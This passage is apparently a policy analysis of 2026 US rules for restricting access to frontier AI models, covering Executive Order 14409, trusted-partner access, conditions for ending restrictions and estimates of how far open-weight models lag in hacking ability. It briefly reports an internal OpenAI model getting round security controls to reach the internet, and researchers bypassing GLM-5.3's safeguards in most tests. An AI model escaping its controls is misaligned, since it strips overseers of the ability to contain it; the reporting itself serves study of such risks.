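Executive Order 14409 was meant to replace this kind of improvisation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access. The testing process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Under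 the framework, a developer can give the government early access to such a model and help it choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model next.

| Stage | Who has the model | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days |
| Trusted partners | Organisations that the developer and the government select together | None |
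| General release | Anyone | Not applicable |

The 30 days in the order are counted back from the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March and used the whole period, the partners would get it around the end of March. The order sets no timing for public release and no criteria for ending the partner stage or choosing the partners.

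The order is clearer about what happens if the government does nothing. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order says that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The natural reading is that a developer may go ahead once the period ends, even if officials haven't finished their tests. In the GPT-5.6 preview, however, OpenAI waited for approval. That preview came before the framework was ready, so it doesn't show how officials apply the framework now.

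There is also no provision for removing a model from the covered category. Unless the NSA raises the threshold, more models will cross it every year, and the category will come to include models that are no longer unusual. The threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check whether the NSA raises it.

An organisation left off the partner list can't use the order to challenge its exclusion, because under its final section the order creates no legally enforceable rights against the government. The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". That could help defenders whom company programmes tend to miss, but they have no right to this help.

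### The unpublished framework and the partner list

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework but did not publish it. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. It could contain a time limit for the partner stage, but the organisations and customers waiting for access cannot know whether it does.

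Three people familiar with the White House's AI vetting plan said that it exempts open-source and open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). There are sensible reasons for the exemption. Open models have lagged behind the best American ones, many come from Chinese companies that are unlikely to volunteer for an American review, and the administration is wary of burdening the industry.

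The exemption is still odd, because open release, the one kind that can't be reversed, would get no review. A developer could also publish an open substitute for a covered model without any record of it under the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models were also largely left out of the framework's preview.

By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after designations in corporate America and reported widespread confusion over how to get it.

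The government remained involved in the autumn, beyond reviewing applications for Anthropic's highest access tier. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported that in October the White House reversed a decision that had blocked British officials from testing advanced US models. Two days after that report, Conner still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework left open.

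### The argument over the administration's approach

The administration argues first that if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws, a foreign intelligence service could use it against the United States. On the day of the June withdrawal, the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Officials also prefer to act case by case. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not equal more national security, and in October Cairncross warned against overregulation and urged closer work with industry to counter China and protect critical infrastructure (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*).

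The record offers some support for this flexibility. The two restrictions lasted 18 and 13 days, and no company-run programme has ended nearly as quickly. Altman disliked the process but agreed with part of its purpose. He told CNBC that a company that wants to release a powerful model broadly should be confident in its safety claims.

Critics from different political camps reply that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had been a preapproval system from the start and that the events of June had confirmed it. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, blamed a lack of preparation and expert hiring for an "almost vibes-based"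 approval system.

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for their view. A congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's pathway. The framework is formally voluntary, but a developer that declines has reason to expect a letter like the one Anthropic received.

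Just Security had predicted in June that courts would immediately block any mandatory permit system without a statutory basis. The administration achieved much of the effect of such a system by issuing an order under an existing export law and withdrawing it before any reported ruling.

The Center for American Progress also warns that, without public rules, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back one company's release while allowing a competitor's. It presents these only as possibilities, but cites the Pentagon's separate legal fight with Anthropic as grounds for distrust. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

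Some of the secrecy is easier to defend. A developer could train a model to do well on a published test, and a detailed account of dangerous abilities might help attackers. But the administration could publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner and the length of the partner stage without creating either risk.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the evaluation standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Agencies would still make the final decisions.

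The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic took a similar position on the day of the shutdown. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

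## Choosing the condition that ends a restriction

Anyone writing a sunset condition should first write down why the restriction exists, because the condition has to test whether that reason still holds. The availability of a comparable model elsewhere weakens the case for a restriction meant to prevent misuse, but not for one prompted by the model's own conduct.

Companies cited both misuse and loss of control in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that whether people can misuse a model depends on the developer's safeguards and tests, while whether the developer loses control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and how well the developer can see what it is doing. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September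 because an internal model had got round security controls to reach the internet.

It helps to state the reason for a restriction in one sentence with checkable parts. A developer might write, "Only verified security teams may use this model to write exploits, because criminals have no equivalent, our filters can't yet tell the two groups apart, and software makers need time to repair flaws." Each of these three reasons can become false, and each suggests a different condition for ending the restriction.

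### A fixed date

A restriction can end on a set date, whether or not the danger has passed. This appeals to people who worry that restrictions will become permanent, because nobody has to measure anything or agree that the danger is over. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

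A developer can defeat the purpose of an end date by setting it years away, renewing it routinely, or replacing the model with a successor whose restriction period starts over. Estimates of the lag for cyber abilities run from four months to a year, so a first date more than a year away needs a specific explanation.

A date always arrives, even if the danger is unchanged. The terms therefore need a default on expiry, which a later section covers.

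### A substitute that others can obtain

This condition tests whether the restriction still withholds anything from the people it is aimed at. Developers have a commercial reason to favour it, since they don't want to hold back a product that a competitor already sells. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

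A related clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, covers models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

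That clause mixes the two kinds of reason. The safety argument has to cover dangerous goals in the model as well as misuse by people, and losing the lead does not reduce the risk from dangerous goals. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. That may be true, but anyone who copies the clause should say openly that it allows the delay to end because waiting has become too harmful, even if the danger remains.

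Two developers can also unintentionally undermine a substitute condition if each cites the other's release to justify its own. A developer that prefers to keep its restriction can define "similar" so strictly that no rival's model ever qualifies.

The condition also depends on the baseline a model is compared with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the thresholds at which companies require stronger protection against biological misuse. OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline.

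A sunset condition should compare the model with what the relevant attackers can get today. If the baseline is a fixed point in the past, a dangerous model still counts as dangerous however many equivalents exist. A fixed baseline makes sense for deciding when to add safeguards, because otherwise every developer could excuse itself by pointing at the others, but it can't show when the model's capabilities are no longer scarce. The test in Meta's framework, as METR quoted it, was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the existence of a substitute would change the result.

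If no substitute ever appears, the capability is still scarce and the original reason still holds. The next section covers how to check.

### Defenders prepared

A restriction could also end once people have prepared for the capability, since the delay is supposed to give them time to do so. Toner calls this time the "adaptation buffer" and suggests two ways to lengthen it. One is to push back the date when a capability becomes widely available. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. If forecasters see a hacking ability coming three months before the first model has it, and a substitute appears nine months after that model, defenders have twelve months to prepare, and restricting access can affect only the last nine.

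Much of the work Toner has in mind does not require AI. For cybersecurity, it includes training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, it includes stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to scale up vaccines quickly. Toner offers these as sketches and disclaims expertise in either field.

This condition should measure adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues define as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. OpenAI's Sam Altman similarly argued in July that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

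Defenders may need the restricted model to prepare. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan puts wide access to defensive tools first. If a restriction ends only once hospitals are ready, denying them these tools in the meantime could delay their readiness and prolong the restriction.

It is also easy to manipulate in either direction. People who want to end the restriction can count repairs that software makers have issued, whether or not anyone has installed them, while people who want to keep it can always point to another water company that is still unprepared.

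Some defenders will never be ready, so a restriction could last forever if their readiness were the only condition for ending it. The buffer, however, runs out when attackers get a substitute, whether or not defenders are ready. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Safeguards good enough

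Developers tend to like this condition because it lets them sell a model widely while controlling it. Anthropic chose it for Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, likewise sets out how the company will confirm internally, and show externally, that its safeguards are sufficient. The condition tests whether the public can use the model without getting the dangerous help. It can also apply to a model's own conduct, but then the evidence has to come from training, monitoring and tests of the model's behaviour, because a filter on users' requests would reveal little about how the model itself behaves.

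As with Glasswing, the developer often sets the condition, judges whether it has been met and profits if it has. It can also change the condition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The February 2026 version separated the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Each change may have had good reasons, but a condition in a policy like this lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it.

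If a restriction ends only when safeguards are perfect, it will never end, because attackers keep finding new ways around them. The condition should therefore state how much failure is acceptable. For models with open weights, even a modest standard may be impossible to meet, because users can remove the safeguards.

### A period of use without serious harm

Laboratory tests miss some problems, so supporters of staged release want evidence from real use. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) suggests that when the evidence is unclear, a developer could first test a model for a sustained period through a closely monitored service.

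A period without serious harm is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. If a share p of users would cause serious harm, the chance that none of n users does so is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p equals 3/n. So if 200 organisations use a model and none causes serious harm, the true share could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, or 15,000 people among a million public users.

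Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it treats the 200 as a random sample of the public, and vetted security teams are much less likely to cause harm. A developer can also make the period appear free of misuse by admitting only very safe users or by not looking hard for misuse, so the terms need to specify who must be admitted and who checks for misuse.

The condition can also go unmet for a long time if every incident restarts the waiting period. It works best for frequent, visible harms such as fraud. It is close to worthless for an engineered pandemic, because years without an attack are weak evidence about the chance of one.

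### Biological abilities that may stay restricted

The main argument for keeping some biological abilities restricted indefinitely is that one successful attack could kill millions, and defences such as vaccines arrive slowly. Few people need detailed help with making a pathogen more transmissible, and the scientists who do can apply for verified access.

Anthropic's policy commits the company to keeping its protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons equally or more robust over time, and includes no condition for relaxing them.

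Toner objects that indefinite nonproliferation needs ever more surveillance. This is a strong objection to a worldwide ban, but a much weaker one to a single company refusing certain requests. Refusing takes little effort, and it still stops casual users after determined ones have found a substitute.

The bigger risk is that the restriction covers too much, as Fable 5's broad filters for biology and chemistry did at launch. An indefinite restriction should name the few abilities it covers, and someone should review that list on a fixed schedule.

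### Any-of and all-of rules

Most restrictions exist for more than one reason, so their terms may need more than one condition. A restriction can end as soon as one condition holds (an any-of rule) or only when every condition holds (an all-of rule).

| Substitute available? | Defenders prepared? | Any-of rule | All-of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Continues | Continues |
| Yes | No | Ends | Continues |
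| No | Yes | Ends | Continues |
| Yes | Yes | Ends | Ends |

A restriction that ends when any one of its conditions is met can end much sooner than one that requires all of them. Suppose there are four conditions, each with a 60% chance of being met within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is met in that time is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%, while the chance that all four are met is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Real conditions are partly linked, which narrows the gap, but adding conditions to a rule that requires all of them still makes the restriction more likely to ossify.

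An any-of rule, which ends a restriction once any one of its conditions is met, makes sense only if each condition alone removes the reason for the restriction. If the concern is misuse, the availability of a true substitute is usually enough. Six months without incident among hand-picked partners is not, so that condition belongs in an all-of rule with at least one other. All-of rules also suit irreversible steps, especially publishing weights. An any-of rule is usually better for moving from chosen partners to verified applicants, because the developer can undo that step.

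A date can set the minimum length of a restriction or force it to end. Anthropic's latest pause uses a date as a minimum. On 30 November, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Nolan reported that it could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January. No date forces the pause to end if Anthropic remains unsatisfied.

A backstop date is joined to the other conditions by "or". For example, a restriction might end when safeguards pass a named test and defenders have finished a named set of repairs, or on 1 June 2027, whichever comes first. The date is the only condition certain to be met, so the restriction will end even if the test is badly designed or nobody pays for the survey of repairs.

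The same certainty makes an automatic end date dangerous if the concern is how the model itself might behave, or if ending the restriction means publishing the weights. In those cases, a public decision on whether to end the restriction should be required on that date instead.

### Responsible Access Policies

In November 2024 Kembery and Reed proposed that developers settle such matters in advance. They called the result a Responsible Access Policy. It would include, at a minimum:

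1. tests of what a model can do under different kinds of access
2. an assessment of the risks posed by different groups of users
3. commitments on when to grant or revoke access for each group

One proposal is to set out access decisions in a grid. The rows are groups such as governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public, and the columns are kinds of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. Each cell records whether the evidence supports access, opposes it or is still too thin to decide. A restriction can then end for one group or kind of access and stay for another. For example, researchers might be allowed to retrain a model while the public can use only the chat window.

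Kembery and Reed want the full report on an access decision to list the conditions that would have to be met for the decision to change. They don't say what those conditions should be, and they expect that modeling what different malicious users could do will be hard.

Two years later, Anthropic's safety policy still lacks such commitments. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, mentions access controls that exempt trusted users from some filters, but has no rule for when a group gains or loses that exemption. A non-binding plan from October 2024, still on Anthropic's policy page (2026), lists a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its intended use as the two criteria for admission. The company's verification programme now has detailed entry rules, so Anthropic has built much of the second element without the third.

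Other companies' policies seem to have the same gap. METR compared twelve of them in December 2025 and found that nine had conditions for halting deployment. Rules for widening restricted access were not among the nine common elements it identified, though an individual policy could still contain one. The passages METR quotes from OpenAI's framework require risk to be sufficiently reduced before deployment, but don't specify which users should get access or when. In May, OpenAI (2026) said that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

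### GPT-2 and Voice Engine

OpenAI has handled restricted releases in very different ways. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months and explained each one.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Larger versions might produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI had weighed how easily people could misuse it and how soon others would replicate it |
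| August | 774 million | Partners had spent months studying misuse and detection |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI had no formal end condition, but in February it promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. Outsiders therefore knew when to expect an explanation. By November OpenAI based its reasoning on several of the conditions above, including experience of use and better detection tools.

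OpenAI would have ended its restriction on the largest GPT-2 model sooner if the condition had been the release of a comparable model by someone else. Two recent graduates published their own version in August 2019, and other organisations had released larger models by November, when OpenAI released the original. OpenAI acknowledged the larger models and said it had kept to its plan partly to provide a complete test of staged release.

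OpenAI set no such timetable for Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It previewed the model in March 2024 with a small group of partners and said it would use the results to decide whether and how to release it widely. It also urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities, and called for better ways to trace the origin of recordings. Progress on these defenses would have been a reasonable condition for release, but OpenAI didn't tie the release to it.

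A year later, TechCrunch reported that the tool was still in limited preview. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was offering custom voices to eligible business customers who supplied a recording of the speaker's consent, which amounts to verified access.

Other companies were already selling voice cloning to the public when the Voice Engine preview began. A substitute condition might have been met on the first day, unless OpenAI could show that its version was much more convincing. It never had to show this because it had published no condition. OpenAI took longer to decide on a wider release of Voice Engine, which it hosted and could have withdrawn, than to decide to publish GPT-2's weights, which it could never take back.

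## Testing whether the capability is still scarce

After testing an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Anthropic researchers wrote on 29 September 2026 that models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Twelve days earlier, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had judged the same model to be about four months behind the best American ones, according to Vonk (2026, *Open weights, no brakes*).

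Both findings can be right because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced in April, while CAISI compared it with the best models of September. Anthropic's comparison is the relevant one for a restriction on a stated ability.

### How to test for a substitute

A tester names the dangerous task, lists ways to do it without the restricted model, compares their results with the model's at equal cost and effort, and checks who can obtain each alternative.

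Whether a capability still appears scarce can depend on the task tested. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 never produced an exploit that let the attacker run code of their choice, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. K3 could therefore substitute, though unreliably, for the strongest models in attacking a small, poorly defended network, but not in writing browser exploits.

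GLM-5.3's results also varied by task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's own scores, the model matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at building exploits. A sunset condition that requires only "similar cyber capabilities" lets supporters and opponents of ending the restriction each cite the task that favors their position.

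The list of alternatives should include rival models, existing attack tools, hired specialists and any public model whose safeguards fail. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for the danger a model adds to what is already available, and warns that people often struggle to agree on that baseline.

A test that covered only the search for unknown flaws would overlook other ways to break into software. Someone who wants to break into Firefox can work backwards from Mozilla's repairs, which Mozilla publishes before it ships them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this, and it produced working exploits for six recent releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each in computing. This works only until users install the update.

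### Equal cost and effort

Testers often give each model the same number of tokens, but attackers are more likely to care about money. Comparing models at equal cost can give very different results. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 70 DeepSeek runs.

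Extra attempts help if failure is partly bad luck. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of breaking the network. The most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, so ten attempts with K3 might be about as likely to succeed as one attempt with those models.

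That figure is rough, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had nobody watching for failed attacks. If a model fails because it lacks a necessary skill, repeating the attempt does not help.

A small token budget can also hide what a model can do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million.

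Scoring rules can also affect how large the gap between models appears. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. Under those rules, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, the test built on the Chrome flaws, and the best American score was 100%. Anthropic counted every attempt and gave credit only for complete exploits. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Whoever writes a sunset condition should therefore fix the budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule before anyone sees the results.

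### Who can obtain it

Scarcity differs between groups of attackers, so testers have to specify which group they are assessing. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Zhang designed the list for pre-release tests, but it also works for judging access to a substitute. For example, whether a group can run a large open-weight model depends on its money and infrastructure.

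A model may also become available only some time after it is announced. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. During that time only selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Everyone else got the substitute in late August. Z.ai's restriction had a fixed end date, unlike any of the American companies' programmes.

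A model's safeguards should rule it out as a substitute only if they work. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, so its refusals would not rule it out.

### Foreign availability in export law

US export law has had a test for substitutes, called "foreign availability," since the Export Administration Act of 1979. The test is met when the target country can in fact obtain a comparable item from outside the United States in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective.

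The export regulations define comparable quality by an item's function, performance and service life, along with anything else that matters to the purpose of the control. They define a sufficient quantity as enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American sales would add little.

The quantity requirement is unusually easy to meet for AI models because anyone can copy published weights, although the chips to run them are still limited. The requirement of an outside source is harder to meet. GPT-6 Cyber could match Mythos 5.2 on every test and still not be a substitute, because OpenAI also restricts its model to approved applicants.

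Foreign availability has seldom led the United States to remove an export control. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) criticized the process for working slowly and decontrolling little. The best-known success came in 1989, when the Commerce Department freed a common class of personal computers for sale to the Soviet bloc, over the Pentagon's objections. In 2015 the department found that China could already get comparable plasma etching machines, which are used to make chips, and the control on them ended that year. In 2023 the department imposed new controls on some types of etching equipment.

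The procedure helps explain the poor record. Exporters had to gather evidence about their foreign rivals' products, and the department that ran the control judged whether it was good enough. Even when the department accepted the evidence, the president could keep the control on national security grounds while officials tried to persuade the other supplier's government to restrict its exports too. In the 1990s, American makers of encryption software had similar difficulties when they cited foreign products.

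The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective, but this is a statement of policy and does not require anyone to lift a control. A sunset condition for a model can avoid this weakness by ending the restriction once the capability is shown to be widely available, and by letting outsiders submit evidence.

### Computer export thresholds

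For computers, the US government instead kept requiring export licences but repeatedly raised the performance threshold above which a machine needed one. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure they calculated from its design.

The thresholds from 1995 onwards in this table applied to a group of countries that included Russia and China.

| Year announced | Threshold in MTOPS | What it covered |
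|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1995 | 2,000 / 7,000 | Military / civilian buyers |
| 1999 | 6,500 / 12,300 | Military / civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 12,500 / 20,000 | Military / civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers |
| 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New measure replaced MTOPS |

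The civilian threshold rose 27-fold between October 1995 and January 2002, doubling about every 16 months. Each increase lifted the restriction on a class of older machines but kept it on the most powerful ones. But every increase needed a new decision, and a 1997 law added a 180-day wait so that Congress could review each one. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

The 1995 change drew heavily on a Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics* (1995). They argued that a control on computers is tenable only if three things are true:

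1. Some uses important to national security need high-performance computers.
2. Countries of concern have the skills and resources to pursue those uses.
3. The computers have features that make them possible to control.

The third premise sets a lower limit for the threshold. Governments can track a few large, expensive machines that depend on the manufacturer for support, but not small, cheap ones that many dealers sell. Goodman and colleagues estimated that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in 1995 and that this level would rise to about 7,000 by 1997. They also found important military uses at around 7,000 MTOPS and from 10,000 upwards. A threshold makes sense between the uncontrollable level and the level that important uses require. Once no important use remains above the uncontrollable level, the control has no purpose.

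The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) that the Stanford study had not assessed how countries of concern could use such computers for military purposes. In 2000 the office called the whole control system ineffective, partly because buyers could link many permitted machines into a powerful one. Similarly, any test that rates a single run can miss what a cheap model achieves over repeated attempts.

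Restricting access to an AI model can't control capabilities that the best open-weight model already has. Restricting a hacking model is defensible as long as it can carry out serious attacks that the best open-weight model can't.

### A threshold that moves by itself

The Commerce Department's January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. Each stronger open release could therefore raise the threshold and free more closed models from the control without a new decision.

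This exemption made no difference at the start. The largest open model with a well-documented training run, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the fixed threshold of 10^26. The exemption would have mattered only once someone published a model above that threshold.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so the floating threshold has no track record.

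The idea is still useful for a sunset condition, because inaction can't delay the change. But "weaker" is hard to define. eWeek reported that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all its gains to further training. Part of that training was practice at finding software flaws. A measure such as model size would have missed the improvement, and a general index would have understated it. A floating threshold for restricted access should use results on the named task.

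### Current estimates of the lag

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to pick a test score and count the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach it. *How far behind are open models?* does this at intervals of five percentage points and leaves out scores that no open model has reached yet. Those tend to be the hardest scores to reach, so the average lag can look short even while the newest abilities remain scarce.

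The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Its page *Open-weight models* lists an average lag for open models of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 index points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI judged that one model with its own set of tests, while Epoch AI averaged over the leading open models.

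CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had overall abilities similar to those of a model from December 2025 and cyber abilities similar to those of one from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber abilities.

| Estimate | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Overall, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
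| Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Overall, GLM-5.2, CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2, CAISI | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3, CAISI, reported by Vonk | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

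The last two estimates disagree less than they seem to. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They say the closed frontier was at this level six to seven months before October. The lag is roughly four to five months if counted from GLM-5.3's release in August.

A sunset condition should count the time from the original model's release to the substitute's, since that is how long the substitute took to arrive. Counting back from today instead shows how far the best open model has fallen behind as closed models have kept improving. By October, two closed models had reached 171.

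AISI found that open models lagged further behind on long attacks than on its narrow tasks. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also cautions that these figures do not predict how quickly open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

### Biology

Biology has no comparable series of dated estimates. The closest evidence comes from August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

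This suggests that the knowledge that test covered was not scarce even then. But the best models were already within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. When every model scores near the top, a test may no longer show which models are more capable. Answering questions about laboratory work is also much easier than making a pathogen, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

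The cyber lag is therefore a poor guide to biology. A fair test would give similarly skilled groups the restricted model, an open model or ordinary reference material, then compare how far each group gets on a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. Without such a trial, it is equally hard to show that biological help is still scarce or that it no longer is.

### The November 2026 chip rule

The lag may now grow. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used such centres abroad to train on chips they couldn't import. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources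 who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to those centres entirely.

Slower releases would lengthen the wait for a substitute. If a closed model gains an ability at a random moment, the wait for a rival's next major release averages half the interval between releases. That is three months if the rival releases every six months, and six months if it releases once a year. This assumes that the next release includes the ability, which it may not.

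The rule can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so it won't make GLM-5.3's abilities scarce again. It may also do less to slow improvements like those Z.ai made without a new base model. By early December, the rule had been in force for less than three weeks, which is too short to change a lag estimate. Until there is evidence of the rule's effect, a sunset condition should keep requiring tests for substitutes and not simply add six months to its date.

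### Mythos Preview as an example

Suppose that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it had set an end date for its restriction based on a forecast of when an open-weight substitute would arrive.

| Assumed lag | End date | Best open-weight evidence by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks |
| 6 months | 7 October 2026 | GLM-5.3, with 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts against 56 for Mythos Preview |
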